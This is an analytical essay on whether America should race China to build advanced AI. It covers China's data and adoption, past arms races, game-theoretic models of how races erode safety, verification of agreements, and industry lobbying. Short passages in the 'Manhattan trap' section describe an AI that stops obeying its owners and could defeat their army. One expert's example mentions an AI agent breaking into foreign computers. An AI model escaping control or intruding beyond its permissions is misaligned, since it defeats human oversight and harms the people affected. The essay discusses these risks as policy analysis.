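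Chinese and American laboratories train mostly on the same Western internet, because Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content and Chinese companies rarely share the data they collect. This weakens the argument that China's surveillance system and huge internet companies give it more training material. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that basic training on such text took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would take only 7% by late 2026. Most of the rest of their training now uses specialised tasks, and Chinese laboratories still buy many of those from outside.

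China's strongest claim to a lead may be in adoption, meaning how widely people and firms use AI. Brookings says Chinese firms put adoption first at home and abroad, partly by giving their models away. Graylin adds that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 700 million downloads and that China accounts for 54% of new industrial robots installed worldwide. These advantages could make China richer or its army stronger without giving it the best model. They are a reason for America to use its existing systems more, which pacing permits, but they don't show whether China would win a race to build the next system.

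### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese official documents support the idea of a race for wide use of AI more than the idea of a race to superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of bringing the country's AI industry to a "world-leading level" by 2030, according to Futurism. That goal is competitive, but it is a goal for an industry. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It names sectors such as science, manufacturing, health care and public administration, but sets no date for superintelligence.

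The Chinese government's conduct mostly fits these plans. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing made Chinese companies ask for permission to buy them, and Graylin wrote in 2026 that apparently none had been sold. A government that believed it was months away from a decisive weapon would probably have bought every chip it could. But Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to depend less on American chips later.

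Other evidence suggests more ambitious aims. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render this as either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can, or general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. Ho sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that Beijing is moving towards a bigger push for AGI. Some companies already want to build it. According to AI Under Heaven, the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 persuaded DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that AGI was a good bet.

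Governments can also change their minds. Situational Awareness, a widely read series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI" it will have a clear path to being competitive, at least while American laboratories remain easy to steal from. Official plans can't rule out a change of mind or a secret programme, but China would still need time to get the chips. Anyone who argues for racing on these grounds should explain how China would get the compute and what signs would show that the programme had begun.

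### Three earlier races

In 1939, scientists who had fled Europe warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. They had good reason to worry, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the year before and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale bomb programme. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans hadn't even got a reactor to work. The Manhattan Project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because Germany was no longer a threat, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

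In the "missile gap" scare, Americans overestimated a rival that really was building the weapon. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In June 1961, American intelligence still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers ready. By September, after studying photographs from new spy satellites, analysts had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead.

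Both fears lasted because the rival's work was secret. Chinese AI is easier to check, since anyone can download and test most of China's leading models. But a secret government project would be as hard to see as a missile site was in 1960.

Sometimes the rival is as close as people fear. In early 1961 NASA was preparing to send the first American into space. A test flight carrying a chimpanzee had gone too fast and too far, so the rocket's engineers insisted on another flight without a passenger. That flight went well on 24 March. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, and on 5 May Alan Shepard made his much shorter flight for NASA. If Shepard had been on the March rocket, he would have been the first person in space, though not the first in orbit.

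NASA's extra test caused a six-week delay, about as long as Anthropic's in 2026. NASA's delay decided who was first because the two programmes were only three weeks apart. All the estimates that give China's lag in months put it at more than three weeks.

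## Working out whether racing is the best answer to a rival

How hard a country should race depends partly on how much it would lose by coming second. When Gagarin beat Shepard into space, the United States lost some prestige but little else, and eight years later it put the first people on the Moon.

Advocates of racing think coming second in AI could be far worse than coming first, because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance over countries without it. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the first mover's head start as almost endless, and fatal for the loser.

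A lead of a few months could plausibly be decisive only if AI improves very quickly. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If AI's abilities double once a year, its systems are about 1.4 times as good as its rival's, a useful but not overwhelming advantage. If AI starts building its own successors and its abilities double every month, the same six months give a 64-fold lead. People who expect recursive self-improvement therefore have much more reason to worry about a delay of a few months than people who expect steady progress.

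Even a 64-fold lead in AI might not let a country dictate to a nuclear power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) sets out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The improvement has to be sudden, because a gradual one would give other countries time to catch up or interfere. It also has to undermine nuclear deterrence. If China could still destroy American cities after America built superintelligence, America would have to be nearly as careful as it is now. An AI might find hidden submarines or disable missile launch systems, but nobody knows whether it could do so reliably enough for a government to risk its cities. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) contains conflicting views on whether advanced AI would change the nuclear balance or would mainly put destructive weapons within reach of more people, in which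 case coming first would give little protection.

The winner also has to be willing to use its lead. The United States didn't use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

### Technologies without a finish line

Another objection is that most technologies, like electricity, have no finish line. If AI spreads through the economy gradually, as steam power did, countries that adopt it a little later can stay roughly level in military strength.

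China may be planning for a race of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the contest into chips, models and applications, and calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then it accepts models that are a year or two behind, and tries to win by putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner. If that strategy is sound, the country with the best model could still lose to one that makes better use of a slightly worse one. The essay concludes that AI safety rules would affect the outcome so little that we can't tell whether they would help or hurt America.

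Even a temporary lead can matter. If a war starts in March, the side with better drones then has an advantage, even if its enemy would have caught up by December. But this is an ordinary military advantage, which governments already weigh against cost and danger. Someone who wants us to accept unusual dangers to come first needs to explain why this race would have a permanent winner.

### How a race wears down safety

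*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. If the winner's caution is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

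A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

None of the teams wants a disaster, but each can improve its chance of winning by being slightly less careful than the others, who then do the same. They stop reducing precautions only when the added danger would outweigh the better chance of winning.

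This table shows the risk of disaster when the range of the teams' abilities is twice as wide as the range of their caution. I calculated the percentages from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

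More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Each team is then less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes a disaster, so it has less reason to be careful. But extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins a large race. If the teams' abilities vary over a range ten times as wide as their levels of caution, the risk of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

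The more surprising finding is that knowledge can be dangerous. If two bitter rivals know each other's abilities, the leader can afford only as much caution as it has lead. With a lead of 0.8 it can be 80% safe, but with a lead of 0.1 it can be only 10% safe, because if it were any more careful, the other team could drop all its precautions and win. (Openness can be safer than secrecy between milder rivals when ability matters little.)

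These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that complete safety is possible, that caution always slows a team down, and that the teams can't make an agreement. But the model does weaken the common argument that a team should race to win because it is more careful than its rival, since a careful team may not stay careful when it races hard against a close competitor.

### Luck, openness and desperate laggards

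In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The chance that a state wins against one rival is

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, d is the state's lead in performance, and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a lead brings victory. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1, and 99% of the time if m is 10.

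More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Luck also changes the finding about what happens when rivals learn each other's abilities. Those who learn that they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, while those who learn that they are close feel more. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so openness usually lowers the risk.

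Frontier AI may be one of the exceptions. A race is expected to be decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and frontier models have mostly been larger and better-trained versions of earlier models. A lucky discovery could still put a trailing developer ahead.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which Trager wrote with Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, examines what the country in second place will do. In the paper, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close may take the risk of cutting corners, and in that case the danger falls if it catches up. So if relations with China are bad enough, a plan to keep it permanently a few months behind may hold it in the position where it has most reason to take risks.

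### Pacing or racing against one rival

A simpler model asks only whether each country paces or races. These are invented payoffs to us, where higher numbers are better.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pace | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 8 | 3 |

We would most like both countries to pace themselves, because AI then arrives a little later but more safely. Our worst outcome is to pace ourselves while the rival races.

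If the rival paces with probability p, pacing is worth 10p to us on average and racing is worth 8p + 3(1 − p). Pacing is therefore better if

10p > 8p + 3(1 − p)

p > 0.6

If we think the rival is 50% likely to pace, racing is worth 5.5 and pacing is worth 5, so we race. A rival with the same payoffs and the same doubts about us will race too. Each country then gets 3, though both would have preferred 10.

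Changing a single payoff can reverse the answer.

| Change to the payoffs | When pacing is best |
|---|---|
| None | If the rival paces with a probability above 60% |
| Racing alone pays 12 instead of 8 | Never |
| Pacing alone pays 5 instead of 0 | Always |
| Both racing pays 1 instead of 3 | If the rival paces with a probability above 33% |
| Both racing pays −1 instead of 3 | Always |

People who disagree about racing mostly disagree about which of these numbers are true. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage, and trusts their own side to use it safely, may give racing alone a value of 12. That value makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had paced.

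Someone who thinks our lead would survive may put pacing alone at 5. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes roughly this position, concluding that America could probably regulate its laboratories without an agreement with China because Chinese laboratories depend so much on American ones. With these payoffs, the rival's plans no longer affect our choice. But the 5 holds only for a slowdown short enough to leave us ahead, so an advocate of a ten-year ban can't use it.

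The last two rows of the table depend on how dangerous a race is. If a race between two countries is likely to end in disaster for both, letting the other win may be better than competing.

When a speaker says we have no choice but to race, we can ask whether he means that winning alone would be better than both sides limiting their pace, or that the rival will almost certainly race. He would need evidence about AI and weapons for the first claim, and about the rival's intentions for the second.

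### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman assign a country a payoff of 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these numbers, the rival only has to be more than 11% likely to hold back for holding back to be the best choice.

They have three reasons for valuing a solo victory so little. All three assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

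The first reason not to race is that it could start a war. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it might sabotage or bomb the data centres. America could avoid this danger if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. But the argument for racing assumes that China does understand the stakes, a project this large would be very hard to hide, and China would think it could win only if the race were close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

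The second is loss of control. An AI strong enough to defeat every other army could defeat ours if it stopped obeying us. If AI improved fast enough to give one country such a lead, that country's engineers would also have little time to test each new system.

The third risk of racing is that the winners might not share their power. A company, general or president who controlled an AI that could overpower China could also use it to overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman point out that many people want America to win in order to protect democracy, and that a hurried, secret project is a poor way to do that.

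This is a good reply to anyone who wants a crash programme to build superintelligence first. It is much weaker against a politician who only wants America to keep a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman accept was the usual view in Washington when they wrote. There would also still be a danger of war if America slowed down but stayed ahead. Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a Chinese general might find that goal alarming however quickly America pursued it.

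In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that countries could favour a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. If so, China and America wouldn't need to care about each other, or about humanity in general, to agree to one, but each would need to believe that the other sees the danger too.

### When the rival hears the argument

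The probability that a rival will pace depends partly on what it expects us to do. Suppose both countries have the original payoffs and each thinks the other is 70% likely to pace, so both pace. Then American officials announce that any slowdown is impossible, and China lowers its estimate to 40%. Pacing is now worth 4 to China and racing is worth 5, so it races. The officials can cite this as proof that they were right, even though their announcement led China to race.

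Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat talk of a race as a separate danger from the race itself. One risk they discuss is that developers will cut corners. Chatham House (2023) adds that a government intent on racing may skip ethical rules altogether if it thinks it urgently needs an advantage.

People in Beijing can easily follow talk in Washington of an AI race. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and several colleagues later studied how the idea spread. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that work, technology companies now promote the idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

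A rival can even see a call for restraint as an attempt to get ahead. Alberto reports that the Chinese response to Amodei's essay called it a "Cold War playbook". That reaction isn't unreasonable, since the essay's plan is for China to stay second.

Talk of an AI race could help start one, but talk alone doesn't seem to have produced a Chinese crash programme so far. American politicians have talked about a race for years, and Beijing's published plans still put adoption first. Chinese companies also have their own reasons to compete, such as money.

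### Restraint that a rival could exploit

Advocates of racing have a strong reply. Even if both countries would be better off pacing, a promise to pace is worth little if nobody can check it, and a country that keeps its promise may suffer if its rival doesn't.

A rival has broken an arms agreement before. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

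The cheating did the United States little harm, partly because it still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. In the example's terms, pacing alone was worth much more than 0. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, the United States would have no such protection against a rival that cheated.

Katzke and Futerman give a similar example against their own position. Suppose America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which America thinks would be as bad as losing control itself, because China would either lose control too or dominate everyone else. A government that cares only about survival will then build superintelligence unless an agreement cuts the 20% chance to below 10%.

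Checks don't have to be perfect to help. Suppose we would catch a cheating rival with probability q, early enough to start racing too, so that we get 3 instead of 0. With the other original payoffs, pacing is best if

p / (1 − p) > 1.5 × (1 − q)

With no checks, pacing is a better answer than racing only if the probability that the rival paces too is above 60%, as before. That threshold falls to 43% if we would catch half of all cheating, and to 23% if we would catch four-fifths of it.

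Checks also discourage cheating. Suppose racing while its rival paces is worth 12 to a country, but getting caught leads to an ordinary race worth only 3. If the chance of getting caught is more than about 22%, cheating is worth less on average than the 10 the country would get if both paced. Each country then does best to pace as long as it expects the other to. Without the checks, racing would be better whatever the other did.

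Cheating would have to be detected early enough to respond, though. If AI improved 64-fold in six months, a report of cheating that took six months to arrive would be useless. People who expect the most decisive advantage have the most to gain from an agreement, but they would also have the least time to enforce it.

### What inspectors could check

In Katzke and Futerman's account, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that arms control treaties are rare because inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that inspection is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones, and when the rest of the economy doesn't depend on the technology.

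AI in general fails both tests, because the same model can help a bank or an army. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them. It would need the largest data centres, which are hard to mistake for anything else, and no economy would depend on the system yet because it wouldn't have been built. A country could also keep its training computers separate from the ones that run its military AI, so inspectors would see few secrets.

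They admit that this would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far fewer chips. Another difficulty is that the companies most likely to build superintelligence sell today's models to ordinary customers and use them to develop the next ones, so forbidden research could look much like their normal work.

Governments might then have to limit what they can count instead of what worries them most. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which each could count from its satellites. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. An agreement to limit AI chips would have a similar weakness, because researchers could keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

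Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its work. If a tenth of a country's declared chips were being used to break the rules, a check of 30 would miss them all about 4% of the time. But no sample of declared chips can reveal an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would also have to track where chips go after they leave the factory, which smuggling makes difficult.

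A country that is behind might not want even an agreement that inspectors could check, since it would have to give up trying to overtake the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, considers a trade in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The trade is modeled on the nuclear bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with nuclear power. The paper finds that such a deal can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, depending on how far behind the laggard is. The Perry World House collection is more pessimistic about traditional treaties and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

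### Company rules that depend on competitors

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that because Amodei doesn't want China to overtake the US, the size of the American lead determines how long democracies can pace AI development on their own.

That may not be enough for what he wants to do. In September he told readers that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even a 12-month lead would only just cover the shorter delay. To get more time, he would have to widen the lead, perhaps with the chip controls he favours, or persuade China to slow down as well.

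The gaps between American companies are smaller still. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because its domestic rivals are seldom more than a few months away. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic helps cause this competitive pressure, because racing to superintelligence to set a good example encourages others to race too. He thinks it could set the same example from second place.

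Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

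Rules that let a company drop a safeguard when a rival does are sensible in one respect, because a safeguard does little good if customers move to a company that doesn't have it. But these rules can also spread one company's failure to the rest. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of dropping a safeguard this year for reasons of its own. If they act independently, each has a 90% chance of keeping it. That chance falls to 59% if each company drops the safeguard as soon as any other does.

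Katzke and Futerman note that if one side credibly promises to hold back as long as the other does, the other side has a reason to hold back too. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators was a small step of this kind. Both companies kept competing, but neither could complain that it alone faced outside evaluation.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments warn each other about serious AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a reporting channel and regular talks (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name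 for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI".

The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to be modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the summit may already have achieved about as much as relations allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

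Before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models and ways to keep human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). But on 17 November, EconoTimes reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese system shut down an American hospital by accident, a quick warning might stop Washington from treating the shutdown as an attack. But neither government could use the channel to find out whether the other was secretly training a more powerful model. An agreement to limit training would probably need some way of counting chips, and Bessent's September proposal left chip export controls out of the discussion.

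## Checking the speaker's interests and the public's consent

Many people who say America must race China would profit from the race. The businessman Kevin O'Leary plans to build a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah despite strong local opposition. He said on CNN that if Americans want China to take over their democracy and free speech, they should "just stop building data centers". Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes him as evidence that the Chinese threat is an excuse for an unpopular industry.

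O'Leary has an obvious interest in the data centre, but he could still be right about China. His interest does affect how much we learn from hearing him say it. Suppose we think a claim is 50% likely, and a salesman would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Hearing him make it should raise our estimate only to 51%. If we also start at 50% for a claim that will lose an executive's company sales, and she would make it 30% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false, hearing her make it should raise our estimate to 86%.

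A speaker's interests matter only when we have to take their word for something, such as what a company's unreleased models can do. If O'Leary gave figures for Chinese data centres, we could check them, and his profits would be irrelevant.

It's also hard to tell whether someone holds a view because he profits from it or invested because he already held it. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China, then launched a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy companies. According to Transformer, the fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He gains if governments take his advice, but he may have invested simply because he expected the build-out to happen.

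### The China argument against particular rules

American companies were using the race argument to oppose regulation well before anyone proposed pausing frontier models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes several cases. In 2018 a photographer photographed Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the answer that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, argued that a set of competition bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China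 to oppose a federal privacy bill.

These speakers assumed that Chinese companies faced no such rules, but the Chinese government was tightening competition enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and passing its own data protection laws.

In 2024, Andreessen's venture capital firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in them, with at least one in every policy proposal, including a request to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

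The argument could be right about one of these rules and wrong about another. A safety test might delay a frontier model, but it's much less clear how a privacy law would. When someone uses the same argument against so many different rules, a reader can ask how each one would slow the work that China is supposed to be overtaking.

### The campaign for a ten-year moratorium

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to President Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, announced a hearing that May and said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect similar remarks in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China",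 a lobbyist said a state-by-state system would slow America down, and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand".

The same month, the American Edge Project, which gets millions from Meta, ran a television and online advertisement that said "America can't lose this race to China". Axios (2025) reported that the advertisement had a seven-figure budget. The policy analyst Adam Thierer used both framings in testimony to a House committee. He said too much regulation would keep Americans from enjoying the benefits of AI and undercut the effort to stay ahead of China, and he asked for a moratorium on excessive state rules.

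Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. In *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, Minkin (2025) calculates from company filings that eight technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. Meta spent $13.8 million of that, Alphabet $7.8 million, Microsoft $5.2 million, Nvidia $1.6 million and OpenAI $1.2 million.

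This total covers more than the moratorium campaign. Axios lists other subjects that Meta lobbied on that spring, such as children's safety online and digital trade. The total also includes $5.4 million from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which was fighting a law that could ban its app. ByteDance presumably did not warn senators about China.

The campaign failed on 1 July, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. States that enforced AI laws would have risked losing their share of $42 billion in federal broadband money, and 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had objected to the plan. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent, had agreed with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final session, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate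 Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which gives the Democratic side's account, quotes Senator Maria Cantwell saying that states need to be able to fight robocalls and deepfakes and make driverless cars safe.

Cantwell's examples show a weakness in the race argument for the moratorium, because a law against robocalls wouldn't stop anyone from training a frontier model. The better argument was that companies can't easily follow fifty different sets of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. But a single strict national law would also solve that problem, so the argument doesn't justify having no rules. If the claim is that state laws help China catch up, someone needs to estimate by how many months.

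Supporters of the moratorium kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). CCIA now says that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how widely firms would adopt AI and how productively they would use it. By November 2026 the leading House bill was instead moving towards a national minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place.

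### Do opponents of delay also oppose chip sales?

Someone who says America can't risk losing a few months to China should also worry about other things that would help China catch up, most obviously selling it advanced AI chips.

Mike Johnson, who rejected a moratorium on AI development because of China, passes this test. In November 2026 he supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Amodei also passes, since he wants tighter controls on chips, but he has a commercial interest in them because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, with export controls among its main subjects.

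The Trump administration has a worse record. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

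David Sacks defends such sales by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own, and that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack". This is coherent, but it describes a race for market share, in which a six-week delay to one model hardly matters. When Sacks said that every month counts, he was talking about a lead in models. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. So chip sales that doubled Chinese laboratories' computing power would reduce America's unaided lead by more than twice as much as a six-week delay would. Sacks could reply that keeping China dependent on American chips justifies a smaller lead now. That may be true, but he would then be agreeing with advocates of pacing that a later benefit can justify a smaller lead.

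Failing this test suggests that a speaker gives his claim about China less weight when acting on it would hurt his own side, though the claim could still be true.

### Do people who say delay kills want to end other delays?

The same test applies to the humanitarian argument. Someone who counts the deaths from a six-month pause should also care about slow clinical trials and treatments that never reach patients. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and most of those deaths could be prevented without a new frontier model because existing antibiotics can cure most cases.

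Amodei does reasonably well here, since he worries more about medical regulators being too slow than too lax. The activists who surrounded the FDA in 1988 did better, because they asked for particular drugs for a particular disease. A legislator who opposes a pause because it would kill patients, but votes against hiring more drug reviewers, should explain the inconsistency.

Silence is weaker evidence than a vote, because nobody can campaign about everything. An advocate could also say that stopping a company from helping people is worse than failing to pay for their medicine. That would excuse his silence on tuberculosis, but not on needless trial rules, which also stop a willing company from helping.

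### Is a slowdown a cartel?

People who ask for a slowdown are also accused of self-interest. Amodei's plan for leading companies to agree, with government help, to limit the rate of progress is a lot like what a cartel would ask for. In a cartel, competitors agree to limit what they sell to keep prices high. Under the plan, the leading companies would spend less on competing, and newcomers would find it harder to overtake them.

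The Financial Times columnist reprinted in The Irish Times considers this suspicion reasonable. He also thinks it reasonable to suspect that the companies want to slow an extremely expensive race or prevent outside regulation. He answers that banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy can also do huge damage, and that we rightly regulate them.

We can also look at what the proposals would do. Before its rivals had agreed to any limit, Anthropic accepted outside evaluators and delayed its next model by six weeks. A company that cuts back alone normally loses customers to its rivals, but six weeks is a small sacrifice. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on state laws, covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would exempt most start-ups, but not one that tried to reach the frontier. A private agreement between five companies would deserve much more suspicion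 than limits that a public regulator sets and explains.

OpenAI gives some support to the suspicion about regulation. Altman backed pacing in September 2026, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes stricter rules for AI companies. The fund had raised more than $75 million by June, according to WYSU (2026). However, one executive's donation isn't company policy. Some people who want a slowdown also have no company to protect, such as Emma Pierson, who would benefit personally from a faster cure for cancer.

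The safety side also spends money. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes Public First Action's support for members of Congress who have backed AI safeguards. Transformer, which has criticised companies for promoting the race narrative, discloses that its main funder works on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* goes further and calls the movement for a moratorium "a foreign-policy gift to Beijing". Whether a moratorium would help Beijing depends on America's lead and on who else would stop, not on whose talking points the proposal resembles.

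### Who agreed to the gamble?

Even a disinterested expert might have no right to risk everyone's life. In his objection to Bostrom, Häggström argues that building superintelligence, which could kill people who never agreed to it, should require something like the informed consent doctors need from a patient before risky surgery. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since somebody would always refuse, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

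Advocates of speed can reply that nobody asked the sick and the old whether they agreed to wait. Someone with only a few years left can gain on average from a launch that would be a bad bet for a child. Most people have decades ahead of them, so a majority vote could force a dying minority to wait for everyone else's sake.

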